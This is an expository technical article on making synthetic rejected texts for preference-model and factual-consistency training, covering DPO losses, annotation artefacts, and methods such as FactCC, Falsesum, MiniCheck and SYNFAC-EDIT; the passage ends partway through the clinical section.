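# Training preference models for factual fidelity on translated or edited expert text

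## How preference pairs are made from expert text

A preference model scores texts and is trained to give the better of two texts the higher score. Developers use it to train language models by scoring a language model's answers and adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The preference model itself is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains two texts for the same prompt, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one labeled "rejected". In the standard procedure, a language model writes both texts and a person picks the better one.

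In specialist fields, the chosen text for a preference pair often exists already, such as a physician's discharge letter or a journalist's news summary. The rejected text is missing, so researchers create one, called a synthetic negative, by altering the expert's text. They paraphrase it, translate it, change its register (the variety of language that suits a setting, such as clinical shorthand or plain speech to a patient), or add or remove details. They hope that a model trained on such pairs will recognise false content, but it may instead learn to recognise traces of the method that produced the negatives.

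### Why the bad versions are scarce

Experts produce a lot of text in the course of their work. One patient in five arrives at hospital with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*, according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents a scoring sheet for machine-written summaries of such records. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*.

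Expert text comes without the flawed version that a preference pair needs. A physician does not write a second discharge letter with the wrong dose, and a draft with a mistake disappears when its author corrects it. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which used large language models to add and omit details in clinical summaries, describes the same imbalance. The reference data already contains the preferred summary, but the dispreferred one is usually "not readily available".

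Paying experts to judge model-written summaries is expensive because the work is slow. Junior physicians who used the scoring sheet needed a median of about eleven minutes per summary, because they had to read the patient's notes first, and senior physicians needed about ten. At ten minutes a pair, which is optimistic, 10,000 pairs would take one physician nearly 1,700 hours. Cheaper raters may judge accuracy poorly. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) warn that people often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. For example, when asked about the capital of Australia, a rater may pick a polished sentence about Sydney over the bare word "Canberra".

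Real corrections do exist, which qualifies the claim that they are scarce. Clinicians now edit notes drafted by software, and each edit leaves a worse and a better version of the same note. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital work, describes a pilot study of 356 such notes in which clinicians changed a median of 9% of the text. Mishra and colleagues point out that privacy law makes these edits hard to collect. Clinicians also edit for different reasons, and the edited notes don't state them. Reviewers found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%, so at most 29.5% had either fault, yet at least half of the notes had 9% or more of their text changed. Clinicians must have made many of their edits for some other reason, probably style.

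An advantage of making pairs by altering good text is that whoever makes the alteration can know exactly what changed. Chaduvula and colleagues, for instance, prompt a language model to put plausible but incorrect claims into correct answers. Such pairs need no separate labelling, and any good text can be used to make them.

### What training does with a pair

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams from the results of their games. It gives each competitor a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. For texts, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

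$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two texts written for it, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a judge prefers the first. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number measuring the quality of $y$ as an answer to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

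Nobody can observe the true reward. A reward model, which is a preference model in the form of a separate network, estimates it from a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The chosen text is $y_w$ ($w$ for winner) and the rejected text is $y_l$ ($l$ for loser). The network's adjustable numbers are $\phi$, the reward it assigns is $r_\phi$, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is small when the chosen text scores well above the rejected one.

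Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate network. The older method trains a language model to earn high reward while a penalty, with strength $\beta$, holds it close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the known solution to that problem: the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

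$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the best model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the frozen starting model (the reference), and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. That factor is hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both texts in a pair and drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains gives each text the score

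$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the DPO loss compares the scores of the two texts in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model being trained, and $\pi_\theta$ for its probabilities. Because the score $s_\theta$ serves as a reward, it is called the implicit reward, and a language model trained this way is also a preference model.

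Suppose a reward model gives the chosen text 2.0 and the rejected text 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen text wins is $\sigma(1.5)\approx 0.82$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.82\approx 0.20$. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.70. DPO can produce the same loss of 0.20. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen text from −60 to −54 and lowers that of the rejected text from −58 to −67. The implicit rewards are then $0.1\times 6=0.6$ and $0.1\times(-9)=-0.9$, and their difference is again 1.5. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

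Neither loss has a term for truth, so all the information about quality comes from the labels. In a manufactured pair, no one judges the two texts; the procedure always labels the expert's text as preferred. The model can lower the loss by using any difference between the texts that helps predict the label, whether it is a wrong dose or a missing abbreviation.

### Fidelity to a source and truth about the world

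"False content" can mean content that lacks factual fidelity or content that lacks factuality. Factual fidelity means that a text agrees with the source it is meant to convey and leaves out nothing it must include, while factuality means that the text agrees with the facts of the world, regardless of the writer's source.

An answer can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and the reverse is also possible. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document, while the answer "Mars" would be faithful but false.

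Researchers disagree about whether generated text may add true information that is missing from its source. Maynez and colleagues discuss a summary that correctly adds "2016" to an article about the race for mayor of London that never mentions the year. They accept such additions if they are factual and improve the summary. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, are stricter. They hold that when the input determines the output, as in translation, only the match with the input matters, and factual correctness is irrelevant. The stricter rule seems better for medical records. A good doctor would probably have counselled the patient about bleeding risk, but if the text adds "Counselled about bleeding risk" when the source does not record the conversation, the next doctor may rely on advice that the patient never got.

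Huidrom and Belz compared fifteen published schemes for classifying errors and found that they agree almost completely at the top level. Errors of content are omissions, additions and substitutions. Errors of form, such as bad grammar or unsuitable style, are a separate category, and a reader can spot them without the source.

Omission fits awkwardly in the list because Maynez and colleagues look for text that the source does not support, and a summary that leaves out the diagnosis may contain no such text. Clinical work needs a broader definition of error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which compares models that write discharge instructions, counts as an omission any clinically salient information that is present in the reference text, absent from the generated one, and necessary for safe and effective care. The last condition matters because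 a summary has to leave some things out. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) stress in *MED-OMIT* that irrelevant facts should go, and that deciding which facts are relevant takes judgment. For example, a patient's love of iceberg lettuce is normally irrelevant, but it becomes critical if the doctor suspects *Listeria*, a bacterium that spreads through food.

### One sentence, six alterations

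Take an invented line from a discharge summary:

> 72F, retired teacher, admitted with new AF; started apixaban 5 mg BID, aspirin stopped; cardiology f/u 2 wks.

The task is to convey this source to another clinician. The patient is a 72-year-old woman. AF is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke; apixaban is a drug that prevents blood clots; BID means twice a day; and f/u means follow-up. In each row of the table, the original is the chosen text and the altered version is the rejected one.

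| Operation | Altered text | Change in content | Change in style | Is "rejected" a true label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Retired teacher, 72, female, came in with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation; we began apixaban 5 mg twice daily and discontinued aspirin; cardiology to review in two weeks. | None | Longer, no shorthand | Not for fidelity |
| Round-trip translation (into Italian and back) | Woman of 72 years, teacher in retirement, hospitalised for atrial fibrillation of new onset; initiated apixaban 5 mg two times a day, suspended aspirin; cardiological control in 2 weeks. | Probably none, but "suspended" is doubtful | Stilted, with foreign idiom | Not for fidelity, unless the meaning has drifted |
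| Plain language | You came into hospital and we found that your heart beats irregularly. Take apixaban, a blood thinner, 5 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening. Stop taking aspirin. See the heart specialist in two weeks. | Age, sex and occupation gone, one explanation added, treatment intact | Almost everything | Only for register, and only for this reader |
| Added false detail | 72F, retired teacher, penicillin allergy, admitted with new AF; started apixaban 5 mg BID, aspirin stopped; cardiology f/u 2 wks. | An allergy she does not have | Two words longer | Yes |
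| Omitted necessary detail | 72F, retired teacher, admitted with new AF; started apixaban 5 mg BID; cardiology f/u 2 wks. | The end of the aspirin treatment is lost | Two words shorter | Yes |
| Omitted trivial detail | 72F, admitted with new AF; started apixaban 5 mg BID, aspirin stopped; cardiology f/u 2 wks. | Her occupation is lost | Two words shorter | No |

A hospital might have good reason to prefer its own shorthand, so rejecting the paraphrase "twice daily" in favor of "BID" can be fair as a judgment of style, but it is wrong as a judgment of fidelity because the two mean the same thing. A model can lower its loss on this pair only by learning to prefer "BID" to "twice daily", or something similar.

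Round-trip translation can also produce paraphrases, but it adds the risk that an ambiguous word will come back with a different meaning. The Italian verb *sospendere* covers both stopping a drug and pausing it, while the English "suspended" leans towards a pause. A clinician who reads it that way might restart the aspirin. That one word can make the pair's label false, and anyone translating thousands of letters will not know which pairs have changed meaning without checking them.

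When the altered text is in plain language, which version is better depends on the prompt. For a cardiologist, the altered text is too wordy and lacks the patient's age. If the prompt asks for a letter to the patient, the altered text is better and the label is wrong. Suitability to the reader is therefore part of quality, not just a matter of style. The phrase "a blood thinner" is not in the source either, but it is the kind of true background knowledge that Maynez and colleagues would accept.

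Like the false allergy, a changed dose is a negative for content. Replacing "5 mg" with "2.5 mg" leaves the style unchanged. The new dose is plausible because doctors prescribe 2.5 mg to some frailer patients, so a reader who knows medicine but has not seen the source would find nothing wrong. Such a pair also concentrates the training signal. A language model computes the probability of a text word by word, each word given the ones before it. The two texts are identical up to the dose, so their terms cancel in the DPO loss until that point, and only the dose and the words after it can affect the loss. In the paraphrase pair, the wording differs from the start, so almost nothing cancels.

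The two omissions are the most instructive pair of rows. Each removes two words and leaves every remaining word true. Without the note about aspirin, the patient may go on taking it together with apixaban, which raises her risk of bleeding. Omitting the note about teaching does no harm and may even help a busy reader. A model that had learned "the shorter text is worse" would agree with the labels on both pairs, although only one of the labels is true. Whether an omission matters also depends on the reader. If the letter went to an occupational health service, her retirement might be the first thing the reader wanted to know.

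### Artefacts, ties and style-only pairs

Suppose someone changes the dose in 10,000 such letters, then translates each altered letter into Italian and back. Every label is now correct, because every rejected text has a wrong dose. But the rejected texts also use "cardiological control" where a physician would write "f/u", and the chosen texts never do. That phrase is an artefact, a feature that the rejected texts share because of how they were made and that has no bearing on their truth.

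The term goes back to Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They studied data for a different task, in which paid workers wrote several kinds of sentence, including one that contradicted a given sentence. The workers often used "no", "never" or "nobody" in the contradictions, so those words predicted the label. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artefact does not make any particular example incorrect. The problem is in the collection as a whole, so a physician who checked the 10,000 altered letters one at a time could confirm every label and still miss it.

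Small edits leave artefacts too. Negatives made only by adding details are all longer than their partners, and those made only by omitting details are all shorter. Mixing the two evens out the length, in line with Gururangan and colleagues' suggestion that balancing artefacts across the labels may be better than trying to remove them.

Artefacts belong to a wider class. A spurious feature is any feature that predicts the label in training but does not make a text better, and it can turn up in pairs that nobody manufactured, for instance when human raters favour long answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe a text by two lists of numbers, its core features $\phi_c$, on which the preference really depends, and its spurious features $\phi_s$. A tie is a pair whose two texts have the same core features and different spurious ones. If $\Delta\phi$ is the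 difference between the two descriptions, then for a tie

$$\Delta\phi=[\,0\,;\,\Delta\phi_s\,].$$

The original sentence and its paraphrase are tied if shorthand does not matter for the purpose. Moya and colleagues label ties by giving each text an equal probability of winning.

A paraphrase pair becomes a style-only pair when the data set consistently labels one version, such as the original, as better. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) use the term in *Style-Debiased DPO* for pairs in which the rejected text is factually correct and differs from the chosen one only in style, and they note that such pairs are ties. Random labels on 10,000 paraphrase pairs push the model towards each style about equally, whereas labels that always favour the original teach it to prefer the original's wording, such as "BID".

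A factuality check alone can misclassify a pair as style-only. The sentence without its aspirin note contains only true statements, so such a check would group that pair with the paraphrase and discard one of the few useful labels. To classify the pair correctly, a person or model that can tell a necessary detail from a trivial one must compare it with the source.

Many manufactured pairs are neither pure ties nor pure errors. Yamamoto and Kawahara treat the DPO gap for pair number $i$, before multiplication by $\beta$, as approximately a sum of two parts:

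$$\Delta_i\approx\Delta_i^{(\mathrm{F})}+\Delta^{(\mathrm{S})}.$$

The first part comes from the difference in fact and varies from pair to pair. The second comes from the difference in style and has no index $i$ because it is assumed to be the same for all pairs, with chosen texts that all follow one template and rejected texts that all come from one model. The factual part is zero for the faithful paraphrase, and the style part is close to zero for the changed dose. If a language model rewrites the whole sentence and introduces a wrong dose, both parts are present, and the loss falls when either grows. Adding more pairs made the same way does not show which part the model has learned because, according to Moya and colleagues, reliance on spurious features comes from the distribution of the training data, not from a shortage of it.

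## Rule-based errors in news summaries

Researchers first generated factual errors in bulk to train checkers for news summaries. Studies up to 2019 had found errors in as many as 30% of the summaries that neural networks wrote, but there were almost no labelled examples for training checkers. The resulting checkers are classifiers of factual consistency, not preference models. They compute the probability that an article supports a given summary sentence.

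The lessons carry over because both kinds of model learn from similar losses. Let $f(d,s)$ be the score of sentence $s$ given article $d$. On a consistent sentence $s^+$ and an inconsistent one $s^-$, the classifier's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(f(d,s^+)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(f(d,s^-))\big),$$

while the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma\big(f(d,s^+)-f(d,s^-)\big)$. Like the preference losses, the classifier's loss has no term for truth, so an artefact that helps a classifier will usually help a preference model trained on the same sentences. There is one difference. A classifier scores each sentence separately, but in a preference pair the features that both texts share cancel, so it matters which positive goes with which negative.

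### The FactCC recipe

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) set out the best-known recipe, FactCC, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They studied the output of summarization models and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, so they wrote rules that produce errors of those kinds. Their program works through articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*:

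1. It picks a sentence at random from an article. The article supports its own sentence, so the label is "consistent".
2. Translation software turns the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. This paraphrase also gets the label "consistent".
3. Error rules run over originals and paraphrases alike. They swap a name, a number or a pronoun, or they negate a verb. The results get the label "inconsistent".
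4. A noise step duplicates or deletes random words in examples of both kinds and leaves the labels as they are.

| Operation | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | some 200 badges his department has handed out | about 200 badges issued by his department | Consistent |
| Name swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | Inconsistent |
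| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | Inconsistent |
| Noise | Snow was predicted | Snow was was predicted | Unchanged |

Unlike the error rules, noise trains the checker not to flag harmless flaws as false statements. Real summarizers sometimes repeat words, for example, without changing the facts.

The program produced 1,003,355 examples, half of them inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on these examples and tested it on 503 sentences from real summarizers that they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent sentences and on inconsistent ones, was 74%. Guessing would score 50%, and BERT models trained on existing data sets for logical inference and fact-checking scored about 52%.

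Kryściński and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the task of a preference model. Each item has a sentence from an article and two claims about it, one correct and one incorrect, and the model should score the correct claim higher. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier model, so its advantage on real errors was small in this comparison task.

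### Why paraphrases belong on the correct side

Without the paraphrases, every consistent example would be an exact copy of a sentence in the article, apart from the noise. A classifier could then do well by rejecting any sentence that did not appear in the article. This rule would fail on real summaries because they reword their sources. Including paraphrases labelled "consistent" penalises the classifier for relying on it.

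The program also inserts errors into the paraphrases, so the stilted wording of machine translation appears under both labels and doesn't predict either one. The 10,000 discharge letters with a changed dose lacked this protection because only the rejected letters had been translated into Italian and back.

If FactCC's sentences were turned into preference pairs, traces of translation could still predict the label, even though the data set as a whole is balanced. This happens when the chosen text is the original and the rejected text is a paraphrase with a swapped name. It doesn't happen when the chosen text is the same paraphrase without the swap, because both texts then contain the same traces.

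The method relies on back-translation preserving meaning, which it doesn't always do. In one example that Kryściński and colleagues published, back-translation changed "the picture" to "photos" and "bribery charges" to "bribery allegations". The second change matters legally because an allegation need not be a formal charge. The procedure doesn't check for such changes, so some of the sentences labelled "consistent" are probably slightly inaccurate.

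The paraphrases did not fully remove the reliance on copied wording either. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) sorted real summaries by how much of their wording came from the article. Among summaries with very high overlap, a classifier trained partly on FactCC data did little better than chance, mostly because it accepted false summaries that copied heavily. The classifier was also trained on a general inference data set, and models trained on such data are prone to the same shortcut, so the FactCC data may not be the only cause.

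### Artificial errors and real ones

A classifier that detects swapped names is useful only if real summarizers make similar mistakes. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared artificial errors, created in two ways, with the errors that summarizers make.

Goyal and Durrett's entity-centric data follow FactCC's rules. For their generation-centric data, they used a model that generates paraphrases and ranks them by probability. They took the tenth-ranked paraphrase of each reference summary, assuming that less probable outputs contain more mistakes, and labelled any new information in it as false. They expected these mistakes to look more natural than rule-based swaps because a model produces them while generating text.

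They then sorted real errors by hand. Only 14% of the summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles had an error, usually because the summarizer had shortened a sentence or fused two. One summary put two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. The error is in how the sentence relates the names, which are all correct. In XSum, the collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that Maynez and colleagues used, 60% of the errors instead introduced information that was not in the article.

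Neither kind of artificial data matched either pattern. FactCC takes each replacement name or number from the article, so it rarely produces the invented information that dominates in XSum. Its wrong claims about who did what come almost entirely from swapped pronouns, not from badly fused sentences.

Goyal and Durrett trained three detectors on each kind of data. One classifies a whole summary, and two classify the grammatical links between its words. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three, first on new artificial errors made by the same method and then on real errors.

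| News source | Artificial errors in training | Accuracy on new artificial errors | Accuracy on real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Entity-centric | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | Generation-centric | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| XSum | Entity-centric | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| XSum | Generation-centric | 96–98% | 52–54% |

On XSum, the detectors were almost perfect on artificial errors but nearly useless on real ones. Training on the more natural-looking paraphrase errors did not help much, and on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries it worked less well than training on the swaps.

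Part of the gap on XSum may come from a difference in what counts as an error. The test labels a summary as false if annotators marked any word in it as unsupported, even if the word is a true addition, such as "2016" in the summary about the London mayor. Models don't learn to reject such additions from FactCC-style data. But there is also a gap of about 20 points on CNN and *Daily Mail*, where true additions can't explain much of it because summarizers rarely add outside information.

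Models trained to correct errors had the same problem. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, trained a model to undo FactCC-style swaps. It restored the exact original in 62% of artificial cases. Of the 503 real sentences, 62 contained errors, and the model fixed 11 of those 62 (18%). It also changed the meaning of 5 correct sentences. The artificial test was stricter because it required an exact match, so the true gap is probably wider.

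Real errors made better training data. With 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people, Goyal and Durrett's detectors reached 66% to 79% on XSum, and the best result came from labels that marked the exact words in error. Those labels worked about as well for a summarizer whose output was missing from the training data, provided that it had also been trained on XSum. But the best detector trained on XSum labels reached only 56% on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, so errors seem to depend heavily on the kind of summary a model has been trained to write.

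A developer who tests a preference model on held-out pairs made by the same process as its training pairs should expect a similarly inflated accuracy. When Goyal and Durrett tracked accuracy during training, it rose steadily on artificial errors but jumped up and down on real ones, so accuracy on artificial errors was no guide to when to stop training.

### Hiding the article

With Falsesum, Utama and colleagues tried to make artificial errors that read like real summaries. A program extracts the actions and participants from an article and its reference summary, shuffles them into lists, and blanks out some phrases in the summary. A language model then learns to restore the summary from the lists and the remaining words.

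To produce errors, the program removes the right answers from the lists. The model must still write fluent text, so it fills the gap with material from elsewhere in the article, which produces an intrinsic error. For example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". A control word in the input can instead trigger an extrinsic error, which adds information from outside the article. The model is trained to do this on examples whose lists also lack the answers.

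This fluency comes with less reliable labels. A FactCC rule changes a known word in a known way, but a gap-filling model may guess the original phrase or pick another that means the same. Utama and colleagues checked 200 negatives by hand and found that 86% of the intrinsic ones and 81% of the extrinsic ones were actually inconsistent with the article. Roughly one negative in six was therefore a faithful summary labeled as inconsistent. In a preference data set, such a summary would form a style-only pair with its original.

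Utama and colleagues then tested for artefacts by training classifiers on the summary sentence without the article, an idea Gururangan and colleagues had already used on sentence pairs. Nobody can tell whether a sentence agrees with an article they haven't seen, so such a classifier should do no better than always choosing the more common label. If it does better, the sentence must contain clues to its label, and a classifier that also receives the article can use those clues and ignore the article.

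Without the article as input, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached an accuracy of 82.2% on FactCC, 78.5% on DocNLI and 69.4% on Falsesum. Always choosing the more common label would have given 50.8%, 53.6% and 50.0%, respectively. DocNLI is a 2021 data set, and some of its negative examples were made by replacing words and sentences in news summaries with a language model's suggestions.

A simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order, reached 70.4% on DocNLI but only 60.4% on FactCC. DocNLI's negatives apparently differ from its positives in vocabulary, while the clues in FactCC depend more on how the words fit together. For example, FactCC's program swaps the names of people, places and institutions freely with one another, so it can put a city where a person's name belongs, as in "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

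Some of these clues are implausible content rather than grammatical slips or odd phrasing. A model can reasonably treat implausibility as a sign of error. But if it relies on plausibility to judge fidelity to a source, it will reject surprising facts that the article reports correctly and accept plausible claims that the article contradicts, such as the 2.5 mg dose of apixaban.

Falsesum's lower figure is a real improvement, though mislabelled negatives account for some of the difference. A faithful summary labelled as a negative looks just like a positive, so the classifier is likely to get it wrong. About one negative in six is mislabelled and negatives make up half the data, so this could lower accuracy by at most eight points, while Falsesum's figure is thirteen points below FactCC's.

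Claims written by people also contain such clues. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same test on scientific claims. Models trained without the evidence scored closer to chance on machine-generated claims than on expert-written claims from the existing SciFact data set. Researchers have since adapted the idea to preference pairs by training classifiers on style alone.

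### From edited summaries to edited documents

Falsesum did better than FactCC on real errors when Utama and colleagues added each to a standard inference data set. Falsesum averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, and FactCC averaged 69.0. However, those benchmarks consist mostly of CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, and Falsesum's training data come from the same outlets.

*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter comparison. The researchers took 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, trained the same large model on each set, and tested it on summaries of articles from that source and from XSum. They measured the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. This is similar to a preference model's accuracy, except that the two summaries are usually of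 different articles.

TrueTeacher also proposes a method of the same name to replace edited summaries. Five summarization models of different sizes summarize each article, and a much larger language model labels every summary as consistent or not. The errors are therefore ones that summarization models actually make. The table lists the results alongside the accuracy that Utama and colleagues obtained without the article.

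| Training data | Accuracy with article hidden | Score on CNN/*Daily Mail* | Score on XSum articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| General inference data only | – | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 82.2% | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| DocNLI | 78.5% | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| Falsesum | 69.4% | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | – | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Falsesum had the fewest clues in its sentences and the best score on familiar articles, yet on XSum it fell 15 points below a model trained without artificial summaries. DocNLI had far more clues and lost only 4 points. A good result with the article hidden therefore rules out one kind of shortcut, but the test can't detect a mismatch between the errors in training and those in use, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise errors in a new setting.

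Gekhman and colleagues also separated the effect of wrong labels from that of unrealistic text. Falsesum combined with the inference data scored 80.8 on average. The score rose to 85.3 when the large model relabelled Falsesum's summaries, and to 85.5 when the researchers used real summaries but corrupted the labels to match Falsesum's error rate. Real summaries with good labels scored 86.4. Better labels and more realistic summaries thus helped about equally, and either one alone gave most of the gain.

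A preference model trained on real summaries could learn to tell the summarizers apart. The large model classified 68% of the summaries from the smallest summarizer as inconsistent, but only 14% of those from the largest. Pairing a consistent summary with an inconsistent one of the same article would therefore mostly pair a strong summarizer with a weak one. Pairing summaries by the same summarizer would avoid this.

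*MiniCheck* (2024) creates negative examples by changing the document and keeping the claim fixed. Given a claim such as "The mayor resigned in May", GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes two sentences that support it only in combination, for example that the mayor resigned the week after the budget vote and that the vote took place on 6 May. It then writes a document containing both. A second version of the document omits one of the sentences, so it no longer supports the claim. A parallel procedure starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts lose their support.

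Neither the claim's wording nor the document can reveal the label by itself anymore, because the same claim appears with both labels and each shortened document still supports claims that do not depend on the missing sentence. Claim length probably remains a weak clue. Longer claims should be unsupported more often, because a claim that combines more facts is more likely to lose support for one of them.

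The best MiniCheck model was trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a data set of claims people wrote to fool a model. It averaged 74.7% on ten collections of human-labelled errors. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost over 400 times as much to run. The best earlier specialised checker was trained on 4.7 million examples and scored 70.4%.

MiniCheck's examples do not convert directly into preference pairs, because a pair needs two texts for one source. But they suggest a way to build pairs whose order depends on the source. If the document does not say when the mayor resigned, "The mayor resigned" is more faithful than "The mayor resigned in May". If the document gives the date and the reader needs it, the longer sentence is better. A preference model could not rank both pairs correctly by length or wording alone.

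### Checkers of 2025 and 2026

The strongest specialised checkers still use MiniCheck's negatives. FaithLens (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged 86.4 on twelve tests, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general-purpose model of late 2025, and 80.7 for MiniCheck. The score combines performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithLens has 8 billion parameters and cost 10 cents to run on 1,200 test examples, while GPT-5.2 cost $15.30.

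Si and colleagues used only existing data, which came from ANLI, MiniCheck's two kinds of altered document, and more complex examples that an earlier project, FactCG, had built from graphs of linked facts. Their contribution was to check the data. A reasoning model generated a verdict and an explanation for each example in the first training stage, and they discarded the example if the verdict contradicted its label. They also dropped explanations that did not help a smaller model reach the right answer, and examples that did not help on a varied set of other cases. These filters reduced 52,000 examples to 28,000. Removing all the filters lowered the average score from 86.4 to 81.2, and removing only the label check lowered it to 83.5.

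The same concern with labels arises in specialised fields. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a version of MiniCheck further trained on artificial claims about finance. Two language models check the labels of the generated examples.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) also edits summaries to create errors, but uses a language model instead of rules. It makes nine kinds of edit. Several are FactCC's swaps, but others imitate mistakes that no simple rule could make. One turns a forecast into a fact, changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". Another merges two sentences and attributes the actions in both to one person, similar to the fusion errors that Goyal and Durrett found. The language model must analyse the sentence and justify the change before it writes the false version. Annotators judged 95% of 100 sampled errors to be valid, compared with 81% to 86% for Falsesum.

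Better labels and more varied errors have narrowed the gap in accuracy between detecting artificial errors and detecting real ones, but have not closed it. When the task is only to say whether a text contains an error, the better of the two InFi-Check models has a balanced accuracy of 93% on InFi-Check's own kind of artificial error and 77% on FRANK, a collection of real summarizer errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, did at least as well on FRANK when its prompt included one worked example.

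Bai and colleagues also had a different language model write the errors, to test whether their checkers had only learned the habits of the original writers. The checkers' accuracy on the harder task, naming the type of error, fell from 92% to 82%. The researchers conclude that the checkers learned the logic of the errors and not surface patterns. The drop could mean that the checkers learned some of both, but the new errors may simply be harder, since the best score among models without special training fell further, from 65% to 45%.

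## Added and omitted details in clinical summaries

SYNFAC-EDIT, which Mishra and colleagues published in 2024, uses artificial errors to train the summarizer itself, whereas the artificial errors in news summaries trained checkers. The chosen text in each preference pair is a clinician's, and a large language model introduces errors into a copy of that text to make the rejected one.

The summarizer writes discharge instructions, the advice a patient takes home, from the part of the hospital record that describes the stay. The records come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified patient data from a hospital in Massachusetts. Mishra and colleagues trained on 5,000 notes and tested on 128.

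### Additions, omissions and their side effects

GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 receives the note and the clinician's summary, writes a numbered list of edits, and then applies them to the summary. ADD instructions insert details from the note that are unnecessary for diagnosis or treatment, while OMIT instructions remove necessary ones. The prompt specifies equal numbers of both kinds and allows at most five extra words.

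Mishra and colleagues also built a reverse pipeline. A small language model, fine-tuned on 20,000 other notes, writes a draft summary, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 corrects it by adding needed details and removing unnecessary ones. The corrected version is the chosen text, and the draft is the rejected text.

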